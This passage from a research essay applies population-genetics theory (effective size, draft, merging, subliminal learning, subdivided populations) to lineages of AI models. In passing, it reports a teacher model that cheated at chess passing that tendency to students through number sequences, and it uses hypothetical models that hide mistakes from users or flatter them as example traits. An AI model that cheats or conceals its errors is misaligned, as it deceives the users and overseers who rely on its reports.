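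A short calculation shows why population size drops out. Let a neutral trait have share x, and let one individual acquire a large advantage. With probability x that individual has the trait, and the trait's share then rises to 1. Otherwise the share falls to 0. The average change is zero and the variance is x(1 − x), as in one generation of a Wright–Fisher population with a single member. If a sweep occurs with probability R per generation, the variance effective size is about

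Ne = 1/(1/N + R).

If a sweep happens every 50 generations on average, Ne is 48 for a population of 1,000 and 50 for a population of a million or an infinite one. Larger populations may also have more sweeps, because they produce more beneficial mutations. In Gillespie's model, diversity at the neutral gene decreases as the population grows.

Market shares can change in the same way. Suppose that, in the invented market of eight lineages, the lineage with 8% makes a breakthrough in coding and wins nearly all the customers. If it is also the only lineage that hides its mistakes from users, this trait spreads from 8% to nearly the whole market, although nobody wanted it. Neher stresses that harmful mutations can likewise become common in biology when a very fit individual happens to carry them. Selection may therefore fail to remove a harmful trait even in a large population with negligible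 drift.

A breakthrough rarely wins the whole market. If it takes a fraction y, drawn evenly from everyone else, the variance is y²x(1 − x) and R in the formula becomes R·y². If a breakthrough happens every ten cycles and takes 30% of the market each time, Ne for unrelated traits is about 111, however many copies are running. This assumes that a lineage's chance of making the next breakthrough equals its market share.

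Neher advises against calling such a figure Ne, because the name suggests that the population behaves like a smaller one without selection. The simulations in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* support him. Diversity first fell at the slow rate expected from ordinary drift and later fell faster because of draft, so no single number could describe both periods. The figure of 111 is useful for comparing draft with other sources of chance, but it would be a poor forecast for the next two or three cycles, which may bring no breakthrough.

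Draft can occur without large, separate sweeps. Neher and Hallatschek (2012), in *Genealogies of rapidly adapting populations*, simulated asexual populations that adapted continually in many small steps. Individuals picked at random were mostly of average fitness, but their distant ancestors had been among the fittest of their time. The wait until two lines of descent met grew only with the cube root of the logarithm of population size. Raising the scaled population size in their formula from a thousand to a million lengthens the wait by about 26%, whereas the wait in a Wright–Fisher population would become a thousand times as long. Unlike in Kingman's coalescent, many lines often met almost at once. *Rigorous results for a population model with selection II* (2015) proved this for a related model.

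Someone who used the standard theory to reconstruct such a population's history would also wrongly infer a recent population explosion from the pattern of shared ancestors. In the simulations, the population's size had stayed roughly constant. A family tree of AI models might mislead in the same way, since a few very successful ancestors can produce the same pattern as rapid growth.

### How much recombination it takes

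Recombination weakens all of these effects, and even a modest amount can largely prevent them. *Selection dramatically reduces effective population size in HIV-1 infection* modelled the spread of a mutation with a 10% advantage and its effect on a second gene. Ne at the second gene fell about twentyfold when the recombination rate between the two was 0.001 or lower, but hardly at all when it was 0.1 or higher.

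The same holds for clonal interference. In a theory that Neher reviews, interference stops limiting adaptation once the share of offspring with two parents exceeds about s·√(N·U_b). With the *E. coli* values and a million individuals, this threshold is only about 3%. It is higher for larger populations and stronger advantages. So if AI models regularly combine traits from several sources, the asexual formulas could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

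### Merging

Model merging is the closest AI counterpart of sex. In its simplest form, a developer averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base. Gilestro trained three specialists, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, as small adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5 base. With a base of half a billion parameters, the merged model had an accuracy of 0.65 over all tasks, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. Geneticists call this the Fisher–Muller effect, in which recombination unites improvements that would otherwise compete.

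The gain disappeared on harder tasks, where the average of the 7-billion-parameter specialists scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist alone. This is because averaging dilutes what each model has learned. If only one of three models has learned a particular change to a weight, averaging shrinks that change to a third of its size. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin raised the same difficulty against Darwin, arguing that a rare improvement would fade if children were averages of their parents. Genes avoid this dilution because a child inherits a gene whole or not at all. Gilestro came closest to this by keeping all three specialists and sending each question to the one trained for it, which scored 0.50.

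Repeated merging can sharply reduce accuracy when lineages cannot refuse it. Gilestro ran three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations, and each lineage learned one new skill per generation. Lineages that never merged ended with an accuracy of 0.80. Those that had to merge with another lineage every generation fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could refuse any merge that scored worse than their unmerged parent learned faster at first but ended at 0.79. Lineages that merged only in the first two generations did equally well without the option to refuse. Merging therefore combined skills sooner but did not raise final accuracy. The study is weak evidence about competition between lineages, because in the main experiment every lineage survived and eventually learned every skill.

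Lineages can also lose the ability to merge. Gilestro found that this happened when two networks were taught contradictory labels, not when they had been apart for a long time, as one might expect from biological species. He split pairs of small image classifiers and trained each on classes the other never saw, for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each then had an accuracy of about 0.50 alone, while the network made by averaging the two reached 0.955. When he taught the two networks contradictory labels for the same images, the accuracy of the averaged network fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of conflicting classes grew.

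Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite conventions for requests such as "sort this list", which does not specify ascending or descending order. On these requests, the merged model scored between 0.02 and 0.16, while either parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted how much a merge would hurt performance, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between their weight changes had no detectable predictive value. For population models, this means that whether two lineages can be merged depends on the trait. Merging two models may combine their coding skills but fail to combine their policies on when to refuse a request.

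All of Gilestro's language-model merges combined adapters on one shared base model. Plain averaging also requires weight tables of the same shape, which rules out averaging a Kimi model with a Qwen model. Merging can therefore separate traits that are inherited together within a lineage, but not the traits that distinguish one lineage from another. For example, merging two Qwen derivatives can combine their improvements, but the flaws both inherited from the base remain.

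Merging also seems too rare to make the population of public models sexual. Gilestro mentions thousands of merged models among more than three million. If that means fewer than ten thousand, fewer than one model in 300 is a merge, well below the 3% in the *E. coli* example. The comparison is loose, because some merges have topped leaderboards and may have had many descendants, and companies do not report how often they merge models internally.

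### Data as a second source of inheritance

A new model can also inherit through its training data, which need not come from the same parent as its weights. In Gilestro's basic model, each generation learns from n samples of its parent's output. Adding m samples of real data has the same effect as immigration from a population that never changes.

Ancestry explains how much diversity survives. Trace two of the samples backwards. In each generation they have the same parent sample with probability of about 1/n, and one of them is a fresh real sample with probability of about 2m/n, provided that m is much smaller than n. If they meet first, they are identical. If a fresh sample comes first, they differ as often as two random pieces of real data. The second outcome has probability

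2m/(2m + 1),

and this is also the share of the real data's diversity that the line of models keeps. The number n has cancelled out. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether the parent's output contributes two hundred samples or two million.

Preserving rare knowledge takes far more real data, because an item that makes up one in ten thousand real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing among ten thousand of them. In Gilestro's trained networks, real data always slowed the loss, but an image generator needed about 10% real data where the formula implied 5%. For traits that models learn from data, drift therefore depends on the supply of fresh examples as well as on the number of models or copies.

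In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. The student can start from the weights of one lineage and learn from a teacher in another, so in a sense it has two parents. A skill can therefore be passed to another lineage before its base model is retired. But the student may also imitate the teacher's faults, and adding more teachers does not necessarily help. Gilestro proves that when a piece of knowledge is rare enough, a student trained on the averaged output of many teachers is no more likely to acquire it than a student of one teacher picked at random. The averaged output is more likely to contain that knowledge, but contains proportionally less of it.

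### Traits that pass mainly between relatives

In subliminal learning, a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same base but not between models with different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

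Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, collected its answers to unrelated instructions, and removed everything about counting or spelling. An untrained copy of the same Qwen model learned from these answers and improved from 27% to 44% accuracy. A Nemotron model, which has a different base, stayed at about 9.5%, although it reached 81% when they trained it on the task directly.

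Harmful tendencies can also spread this way. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at chess generated only number sequences. After training, students with the same base model tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11% before. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

A common base makes this kind of transfer much stronger, but it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small teacher and student models had in common. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured how much the animal's probability had risen in those students.

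| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The students in these results learned from number sequences. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word. With this method, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and related pairs had no consistent advantage. The preference passed partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name. When they removed animal names from the comparison in one version of this experiment, transfer dropped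 sharply.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning, usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it after training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Neither study shows how often the effect occurs in commercial training.

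The effective number of lineages therefore depends on whether a trait is visible in a model's output. The earlier correction for training on a rival's output, which lowered the number from 3.9 to 2.8, applies to traits the student model can pick up from the text, such as a writing style or a factual error. For a hidden preference that hardly passes between different base models, the number stays close to 3.9. But among derivatives of a single base model, even data that look harmless could spread such a preference, so those derivatives are less independent than their separate training would suggest.

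### Copied recipes

Developers can also copy a training method without using anyone else's weights or outputs, as when Cursor applied the Composer 2 recipe to Kimi K2.5 again. Copying a recipe transfers an improvement without the original model's other traits. If a laboratory's rivals can apply its coding breakthrough to their own models, its lineage is less likely to displace theirs. Suppose a breakthrough occurs every ten cycles, and imitation reduces the market share each one wins from 30% to 5%. Ne for unrelated traits in the weights then rises from about 111 to 4,000.

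The recipe may have side effects, which spread to every lineage that adopts it. Preference training is a plausible example, since it made Tulu 3's answers more alike in experiments by Begin and colleagues. Copying recipes can therefore preserve diversity in traits that come from the base weights while reducing it in traits that come from training methods. The speed of imitation also matters, because a rival that needs a year to reproduce a breakthrough may lose its customers in the meantime.

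## One base model with thousands of derivatives: very unequal numbers of offspring

Ne falls only slightly below the census size when some parents are a few times as likely to reproduce as others. Public AI models have far more unequal numbers of offspring. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tuned versions of 4,121 base models and found that 52 of the base models, or 1.3%, accounted for 80% of those versions. Even if those 52 had equal shares, the effective number of base models would be only about 81.

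### The shape of the families

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 heads a family of 147 models in the data of Laufer and colleagues. The base model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, and one has many more than the other. The family spans five generations.

Most model families are wide and shallow, although a few lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long. Of the 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent, only about 21% also have a recorded grandparent, and 6% a great-grandparent. The model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. The ten largest families grew slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

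Siblings in these families resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, partly because their traits tend to change in the same direction. The licence differs between parent and child in 15% of cases, and 84% of these changes follow a single order, mostly from restrictive company licences to permissive ones. The task differs in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes follow a single order. Such consistent change is not drift, because it would happen in the same way in a population of any size. Two derivatives can therefore share a trait that neither inherited, so common ancestry alone understates how alike they are.

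*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, of which 685,139 could be placed in a network of parents and children. The network includes 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. Merges make up about one in 177 of all the models on Hugging Face, which is more than the earlier estimate of fewer than one in 300 but below the 3% threshold in the *E. coli* example.

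Few derivatives become parents. Wei and colleagues found 29,286 models that had both a parent and at least one derivative, which is less than 5% of all the derivatives in the network. Even these rarely replaced their parents as a starting point for others. For each one, Wei and colleagues looked at the models released in the next 90 days. If X of those descended from the new model only, Z from its parent only, and Y from both, the new model's disruption index is

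(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

The index is 1 if all developers switched to the new model and −1 if they all stayed with its parent. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1.

The largest connected part of the network contains 44% of its models. It combines several lineages, because models with several parents link families that started from different base models, such as BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B. However, both maps omit many real relationships. For example, Hugging Face's records do not link Qwen2 to Qwen3, and Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families.

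The counts by Laufer and colleagues give an inbreeding effective size (Ne) of 152. The 191,072 fine-tuned models form about 18.3 billion pairs, of which 119.8 million are siblings, so two fine-tuned models picked at random have the same parent about once in 152 times.

### Sweepstakes reproduction

Many marine animals also have very unequal numbers of offspring. A female cod releases millions of eggs, and nearly all the young die early. The geneticist Dennis Hedgecock compared this reproduction to a sweepstakes, because a few parents that happen to spawn at the right time and place may produce much of the next generation, while most leave no surviving offspring.

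Eldon and Wakeley (2006), in *Coalescent processes when the distribution of offspring number among individuals is highly skewed*, worked out what such reproduction does to a family tree. Their model extends the Moran process. At each step, one individual chosen at random ends up with Y copies, including itself, and Y − 1 others die. In the ordinary Moran process Y is always 2. With N individuals, two lines of descent meet in a given step with probability

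E[Y(Y − 1)] / (N(N − 1)),

a formula that *On the eigenvalue effective size of structured populations* gives in its diploid form.

Suppose that N is 1,000 and Y is 2 in almost every step, but 500 once in 10,000 steps. The average of Y(Y − 1) is then about 27 instead of 2, so this rare event accounts for 93% of all meetings between pairs of lines. When it happens, half the population has the same parent. If someone traces twenty lines of descent back through that step, about ten of them meet at once.

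Geneticists call the resulting trees multiple-merger coalescents. In Kingman's coalescent only two lines meet at a time, because three individuals in a Wright–Fisher population have the same parent with probability 1/N², which is negligible when N is large. Eldon and Wakeley found that their model has five possible limits for large populations, depending on how reproduction and mutation scale with population size. One limit is the usual theory, and the other four make very different predictions about diversity.

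Three fine-tuned models picked at random have the same parent more often than the usual Wright–Fisher model predicts. A Wright–Fisher population of 152 matches how often pairs share a parent in the data of Laufer and colleagues, and in that population three random individuals would share a parent about once in 23,000 times. The data contain 193 billion triples of siblings, or one in every 6,000 possible triples. A Wright–Fisher population would need 78 members to match that rate.

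### How the tail of the distribution sets the timescale

Schweinsberg (2003), in *Coalescent processes obtained from supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, showed how the result depends on the chance of very large families. In his model, N parents have independent numbers of offspring, more than N in total, and N of the offspring survive, chosen at random. The probability that a parent has at least k offspring falls as

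C·k^(−α)

for large k, where C is a constant. The smaller the tail exponent α, the more common are giant families.

| Tail exponent α | How the wait until two lines meet depends on N | Order of magnitude for N = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Proportional to N | 1,000,000 generations |
| Between 1 and 2 | Proportional to N^(α−1) | 1,000 generations if α = 1.5 |
| 1 | Proportional to log N | 14 generations |
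| Below 1 | Does not grow with N | 2 generations if α = 0.5 |

A rough calculation explains the second row. A family can make up a large part of the next generation only if its parent has on the order of N offspring. Each parent has that many with probability proportional to N^(−α). There are N parents, so such a family appears with probability proportional to N^(1−α) per generation, or about once every N^(α−1) generations.

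If α is above 2, the wait for a giant family is longer than N generations, and ordinary small families have usually merged the lines by then. If α is between 1 and 2, the giant families come first. If α is below 1, the distribution of offspring numbers has no finite mean, and the largest family makes up a sizeable share of every generation. *Universality classes for the coalescent structure of heavy-tailed Galton-Watson trees* (2023) finds that in populations of varying size too, when α is between 1 and 2, lines merge through single births comparable in size to the whole population.

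Wei and colleagues counted the direct derivatives of each AI model and fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.92 to the models with at least five. They do not say whether this exponent describes the probability of exactly k derivatives, as is usual, or of at least k, as Schweinsberg's α does. If they follow the usual convention, the comparable value of α is 0.92, in the bottom row of the table; otherwise it is 1.92, just below the boundary at 2.

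The sibling counts do not support such an extreme result. In Schweinsberg's model with α below 1, the chance that two offspring share a parent approaches 1 − α in a large population, which would be 8%. For fine-tuned models it is 0.7%. The numbers of sibling pairs and triples also imply that the model with the most fine-tuned children had between about 4,800 and 10,500 of them, at most 5.5% of the total. The power law therefore probably does not hold for the largest families. Part of the discrepancy could also arise because Wei and colleagues included adapters and quantized models and counted offspring over almost four years instead of one generation. Nobody can yet say with confidence which row applies to AI models.

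### Why one Ne is not enough

For α = 1.5 and N = 10^6, a Wright–Fisher population of about 1,000 would give roughly the right waiting time for two lines to meet, but the wrong family tree. Schweinsberg's lectures, *The genealogy of branching processes*, give the sizes of mergers when many lines remain. With α = 1.5, three quarters of mergers join two lines, one eighth join three, and one eighth join four or more. Each merger reduces the number of lines by two on average, compared with one in Kingman's coalescent. Such a population has no coalescent effective size, because Kingman's coalescent never joins more than two lines at once, whatever its speed.

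The ratio Ne/N also changes with population size. If α is 1.5 and a population grows from a thousand to a million, the wait for two lineages to reach a common ancestor becomes only about 32 times as long. Applying a ratio measured in a small population to a large one would therefore greatly overstate Ne. *Population Growth Combined with Wide Offspring Distributions can Increase Fixation Rate* (Alter and Louzoun) describes models in which a larger population even has less diversity, because rare giant families matter more as it grows. So adding public models does not necessarily make the whole population more diverse.

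Short records are misleading too. With a million individuals and α = 1.5, a family takes over much of the population only about once in 1,000 generations. Someone who measured the variance in offspring numbers over fifty generations would probably see no such family and would overestimate Ne. AI models have been through far fewer than fifty cycles.

### Rare jumps and advantageous variants

Two populations can have the same variance effective size and still differ greatly in which variants take over. *Generalized population models and the nature of genetic drift* (Der, Epstein and Plotkin, 2011) compares a broad class of models in which the change in a type's share has the same mean and variance as in the Wright–Fisher process. Diversity, measured as the probability that two individuals differ, declined in the same way in all of them. But the chance that an advantageous variant takes over,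 and the time a neutral one needs to take over or vanish, could differ from the Wright–Fisher values by orders of magnitude. In some models, a new advantageous variant was certain to take over despite drift.

The earlier example of coding breakthroughs shows how this can happen. A breakthrough occurs every ten cycles on average and wins its lineage 30% of the market, which gives an Ne of about 111 for unrelated traits. If a type has 0.1% of the market and a 5% advantage per cycle, the standard formula with Ne = 111 gives it a 1.1% chance of taking over.

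Suppose breakthroughs are the only source of chance. Over ten cycles, the type's advantage multiplies its share by about 1.65 while it is rare, and one breakthrough elsewhere multiplies it by 0.7. The product is 1.15, so the type grows in the long run and is certain to take over eventually. With a 3% advantage, the product is only 0.94, and the type would shrink unless it had a breakthrough itself.

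The variance is the same in both calculations, but Wright–Fisher drift disturbs a rare type in every generation and can easily eliminate it. Breakthroughs interrupt selection only occasionally, and each one removes only a fraction of the type. The certainty is an idealisation, since a real type with few copies could still die out through chance events affecting individual copies. Der and colleagues found that some models with jumps explain fruit fly population data better in some respects than the Wright–Fisher model.

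### Luck and selection in Atlantic cod

Individuals that leave far more offspring than others may be lucky, or they may have better genes. Árnason, Koskela and colleagues tried to determine which explanation fits Atlantic cod in *Sweepstakes reproductive success via pervasive and recurrent selective sweeps* (2023). They sequenced the genomes of cod from two places in Iceland, counted how many genetic variants were rare, common or in between, and compared the counts with the predictions of three models.

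Kingman's coalescent, which represents reproduction without a sweepstakes, fitted poorly even when Árnason and colleagues allowed for population growth. In the second model, random parents occasionally produce enormous families by pure luck. This model fitted better and matched the rarest variants well, but with its best-fitting exponent, 1.16, it predicted too many variants of intermediate frequency and too few that were fairly rare or very common.

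The third model, with frequent selective sweeps, gave the best overall fit, and Árnason and colleagues conclude that selection is the main cause of the cod's unequal reproduction. They also tested hidden subpopulations, past changes in population size and selection against harmful mutations, but none of these explanations fitted as well.

Luck could still play a part. Repeated population crashes can produce patterns similar to those from sweeps, and the sweep model fit the way variants are inherited together only if about a tenth of the sweeps affected whole chromosomes, as a crash would. The sweep model also fit the rarest variants less well than the pure-luck model did. Árnason and colleagues suggest that luck may first make a mutation common enough for selection to act on it.

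This method is hard to apply to AI models. In cod, recombination separates a beneficial mutation from distant parts of the genome, so a sweep affects some regions more than others, whereas a lucky parent passes on its whole genome. A fine-tuned model inherits all of its parent's weights whether that parent was lucky or superior. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is a closer parallel because it rarely or never exchanges genes. *Multiple Merger Genealogies in Outbreaks of Mycobacterium tuberculosis* studies multiple mergers in that bacterium, but in a clonal population a lucky ancestor and a superior one can leave very similar family trees.

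### Why a base model becomes popular

Selection accounts for some of the success of popular base models. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing it against other candidates, and other developers presumably make similar comparisons. It is harder to say how much selection contributes to the inequality.

Bhandari and colleagues fitted each base model's growth with a formula first used for citations of scientific papers. If t is the time since release in months, the expected number of fine-tuned versions is

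e^(λ·Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1,

where Φ rises from 0 to 1, μ and σ set the timing, and λ is the model's "relative fitness". The curve fitted most models reasonably well. But λ comes from the number of fine-tuned versions itself, so a high value shows only that a model was popular, whatever the cause. Bhandari and colleagues think that company strategy and a model's position in the ecosystem matter as well as its intrinsic quality.

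Early success also predicted later success poorly in at least one case. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* later counted 2.2 billion downloads of all models over five years, and R1 had 2.8% of the downloads of models released in the final year. Unless the two sources count downloads very differently, the forecast was more than twenty times too high.

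The two apparently identical uploads of the image generator Stable Diffusion, mentioned earlier, come close to a natural experiment. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, stable-diffusion-v1-5 has 2.4% of downloads in the final year's group and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive has 1.1%. If the weights are identical, quality cannot explain why one is downloaded more than twice as often. Perhaps more tutorials and programs point to the first upload. Software can inflate a model's download count. For example, the program vLLM downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever it runs certain automatic tests, although hardly anyone uses that model.

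A small early lead, whether from quality or luck, could also grow into thousands of derivatives. Okada and Hallatschek (2021), in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, note that population expansions amplify differences in family size. The number of public models has grown very quickly, and developers who build on a familiar model add to the tools and examples that attract other developers.

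The reason for a base model's popularity matters little for traits that developers ignore when choosing it. A hidden flaw in the weights reaches thousands of derivatives whether the model became popular by luck or because developers preferred it. The reason matters more for traits that help a model get chosen. If developers prefer models that sound confident, for instance, and those models more often hide their mistakes, selection will favour that flaw every time developers choose a new base model. If popularity were pure luck, the flaw's chance of being in the next popular model would equal its share among the candidates.

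## Developers as subpopulations that host many copies

A company that keeps its weights private runs every copy of its models on servers it owns or rents. A population of such models therefore consists of groups, one per developer. Geneticists call a subpopulation a deme if its members compete mainly with each other. Each developer's group fits this definition in part, because its copies share one stock of chips, and one model can gain copies only if another loses some or the company gets more chips. But copies from different companies also compete for customers, which members of different demes don't do in the standard theory.

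### The island model

The theory of subdivided populations starts with the island model in Wright's *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931). In this model, every subpopulation, or deme, has the same number of members and exchanges the same small fraction of them with a common pool each generation. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) lists the other assumptions: there are infinitely many demes, migrants are equally likely to come from any of them, no deme ever dies out, there is no selection or mutation, and migration and drift have reached a balance.

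Wright's measure of how much the demes differ is F_ST. If p is a type's share within a deme and p̄ its average share over all demes, then

F_ST = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

F_ST is 0 if the type has the same share in every deme and 1 if each deme consists entirely of one type. Suppose each of five developers runs a single model, and two of the five models flatter their users. The mean share of flattering copies across developers, p̄, is 0.4, so p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.24. The variance between developers is also 0.24, so F_ST, which is the ratio of that variance to p̄(1 − p̄), is 1.

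In the island model, F_ST settles at a level that depends on the number of migrants. Let a haploid deme have n members, of which M are new arrivals each generation. Two lines of descent traced back from the same deme meet with probability 1/n per generation, and one of them leaves the deme with probability of about 2M/n. F_ST is the probability that they meet before either leaves:

F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 2M).

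For a given number of migrants, F_ST does not depend on the size of the deme, because drift and migration both change a larger deme more slowly. One migrant per generation, a rule of thumb among conservation managers, holds F_ST at a third. Gilestro's earlier result on real training data has the same form. He compares it with a finding that about 250 documents can install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest train on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

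### How subdivision can raise Ne

Charlesworth, Charlesworth and Barton (2003), in *The Effects of Genetic and Geographic Structure on Neutral Variation*, explain how dividing a population into subpopulations affects its effective size by following two lines of descent. If five developers each run 200,000 copies of one model, and every copy counts as an individual, the census size N is one million. In this example, one copy at each developer descends from a copy at another developer in each cycle.

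Two lines that start at different companies need an average of 400,000 cycles to arrive at the same one. From there they need another million cycles on average to meet, exactly as in an undivided population of a million. Some pairs meet much sooner, because they are in a group of only 200,000, but others separate first and take very long to come together again, and the two effects balance. Four fifths of random pairs start at different companies, so the average wait for all pairs is 1.32 million cycles, and Ne is 1.32 million. The general result is

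Ne = N/(1 − F_ST).

Subdivision therefore makes Ne larger than the number of individuals. The difference grows with fewer migrants, and one migrant per hundred cycles gives an Ne of 33 million. These figures use the version for a limited number of demes, which Nei and Takahata (1993) derived in *Effective Population Size, Genetic Diversity, and Coalescence Time in Subdivided Populations*. With one migrant per cycle and only five demes, F_ST is 0.24 instead of a third.

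This happens because each deme supplies a fixed share of every generation. Chance can eliminate a type from a deme but not the deme itself, so different types survive in different demes. In Nei and Takahata's example, female macaques stay in the troop where they were born, so DNA inherited only from the mother differs much more between troops than within them. If there is no migration, F_ST reaches 1 and Ne is infinite, as in the earlier case of four developers who each replace their own model every cycle.

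However, an Ne of 1.32 million is unrealistic for AI companies. Whitlock and McCauley give a formula for how long F_ST takes to get halfway to equilibrium. With 200,000 copies per company and one migrant per cycle, the haploid version gives about 46,000 cycles, or more than 11,000 years at three months per cycle. Real companies start all their copies from the same weights, so their fleets are uniform from the first day.

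### When some demes contribute more than others

The increase in Ne also depends on equal contributions. Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, allowed demes to differ in size, success and migration. Let u_i be the share of the distant future population that descends from deme i, n_i the size of that deme, and F_i its F_ST. Their formula then amounts to

1/Ne = Σ u_i²(1 − F_i)/n_i.

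If all demes have the same size and the same F_ST, this becomes

Ne = N / ((1 + V)(1 − F_ST)),

where V is the variance of the demes' contributions, scaled so that the average contribution is 1. Subdivision now lowers Ne whenever V is larger than F_ST/(1 − F_ST). Suppose the five companies contribute 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of the ancestry of future models. V is then 1.08. With F_ST at 0.24, Ne is about 636,000, roughly half of what equal contributions would give and well below the million copies. Whitlock and Barton conclude that subdivision usually reduces Ne, contrary to what the island model suggests.

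A company's contribution in this sense can differ greatly from its market share. *The coalescent in an island model of population subdivision* finds that lines of descent tend to accumulate in subpopulations that receive few migrants or send out unusually many. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory that trains its own base models and publishes the weights. It might serve few customers and still be the source of most later models.

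This matters when measuring Ne from changes in a trait's share. Suppose a small laboratory's models have an unusual trait, and larger companies gradually adopt those models. The trait's share of all running copies rises because of migration, not luck or any advantage of the trait. Hössjer, Laikre and Ryman (2023), in *Assessment of the Global Variance Effective Size of Subdivided Populations*, show that such effects of migration cancel out if each deme is weighted by its long-term contribution to ancestry. They add that these contributions are hard to estimate because they depend on migration rates that nobody knows well. The best interval between two measurements is also proportional to Ne, which is unhelpful when the population's whole history covers only a few cycles.

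### What moves between companies

Different traits move between AI companies in different ways. Employees who change jobs take know-how, such as a method for filtering training data, but normally no weights. A published method can reach every company in the same month. Distillation mainly passes on the traits that show in a model's output, while licensed or openly published weights pass on all of them.

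M therefore differs between traits. Five laboratories could have an F_ST near 0 for a training method they all read about and an F_ST of 1 for a quirk of their base weights. Similarity also doesn't prove exchange. Whitlock and McCauley note that two demes that receive migrants from the same sources will resemble each other even if they never exchange migrants. Two laboratories that follow the same published papers would resemble each other for the same reason.

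An observed F_ST also can't reliably give the average amount of exchange. If half of the demes receive ten migrants per generation and the other half receive none, the average F_ST is 0.52. Putting this into the formula gives 0.45 migrants per generation, but the true average is 5. A few secretive companies among many open ones could bias an estimate for AI just as badly.

Adopting another company's weights also differs from the other channels because it may replace a company's entire fleet with copies of a single model. Cursor came close to this when it based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. In the island model, by contrast, migrants come one at a time and mix with the residents.

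### Extinction and recolonisation

When a whole deme, or local population, dies out and a few founders from elsewhere replace it, biologists call this extinction and recolonisation. Nei and Takahata warn that in species where this happens often, such as *E. coli* and fruit flies, Ne can be much smaller than the actual number of individuals.

An example with five developers shows how much smaller Ne is. Suppose that in each cycle every company has a 10% chance of retiring its model and filling its servers with copies of a rival's, chosen at random from the other four. If we trace the lines of two companies backwards, they reach the same company after about 21 cycles on average. They then meet at once, because all copies in that company come from one set of weights, so Ne is about 21. In the island model, they would need another million cycles to meet.

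The table compares this with an island model in which the same fraction of copies has parents at another company, but each copy arrives separately.

| Chance per cycle that a copy's parent is at another company | Ne if copies arrive separately | Ne if a company replaces its whole fleet at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,160 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,016 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,003 | 6 |

The number of copies does not affect the last column. With two million copies per company instead of 200,000, Ne would still be 21. Ne exceeds the number of companies in every row because some or all fleets stay unchanged in most cycles.

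Nobody has published data on how often companies replace a fleet this way. The chance may be close to zero for frontier laboratories because they mostly train their own base models, but companies that build products on other people's weights may switch often. A bankruptcy has the same effect if a rival takes over the failed company's customers and serves them with its own model. Training a new base model from scratch is different because it adds a new type to the population without copying anyone's weights. These figures leave out the further drift from shocks that only change companies' market shares.

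The theory's simpler formulas cannot replace this direct calculation. Wakeley and Aliacar (2001), in *Gene genealogies in a metapopulation*, found that with extinction and recolonisation, family trees still take the standard form after a short initial phase. But their result requires many demes and many possible sources of founders, and five companies are too few to meet either condition.

If selection acts only when companies replace their fleets, it is not ten times as effective with an Ne of 201 as with an Ne of 21. Suppose one of the five models has a trait that makes companies 10% less likely to choose it as a replacement. If companies switch one at a time, the trait ends up in all five fleets with probability 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a trait that makes no difference. These odds are the same whether companies switch every year or every decade, because rare switching slows selection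 and chance equally.

Barton calculated how extinction and recolonisation affect a new favourable variant's chance of spreading through the whole population. If the founders of each new colony come from many demes, the chance falls by at most half. It can fall much further if all founders of a colony are alike, as they are when a company copies one model. The chance doesn't fall by the same factor as Ne in either case, so an Ne based on neutral traits gives the wrong probability that a favoured trait will spread.

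### Selection within and between groups

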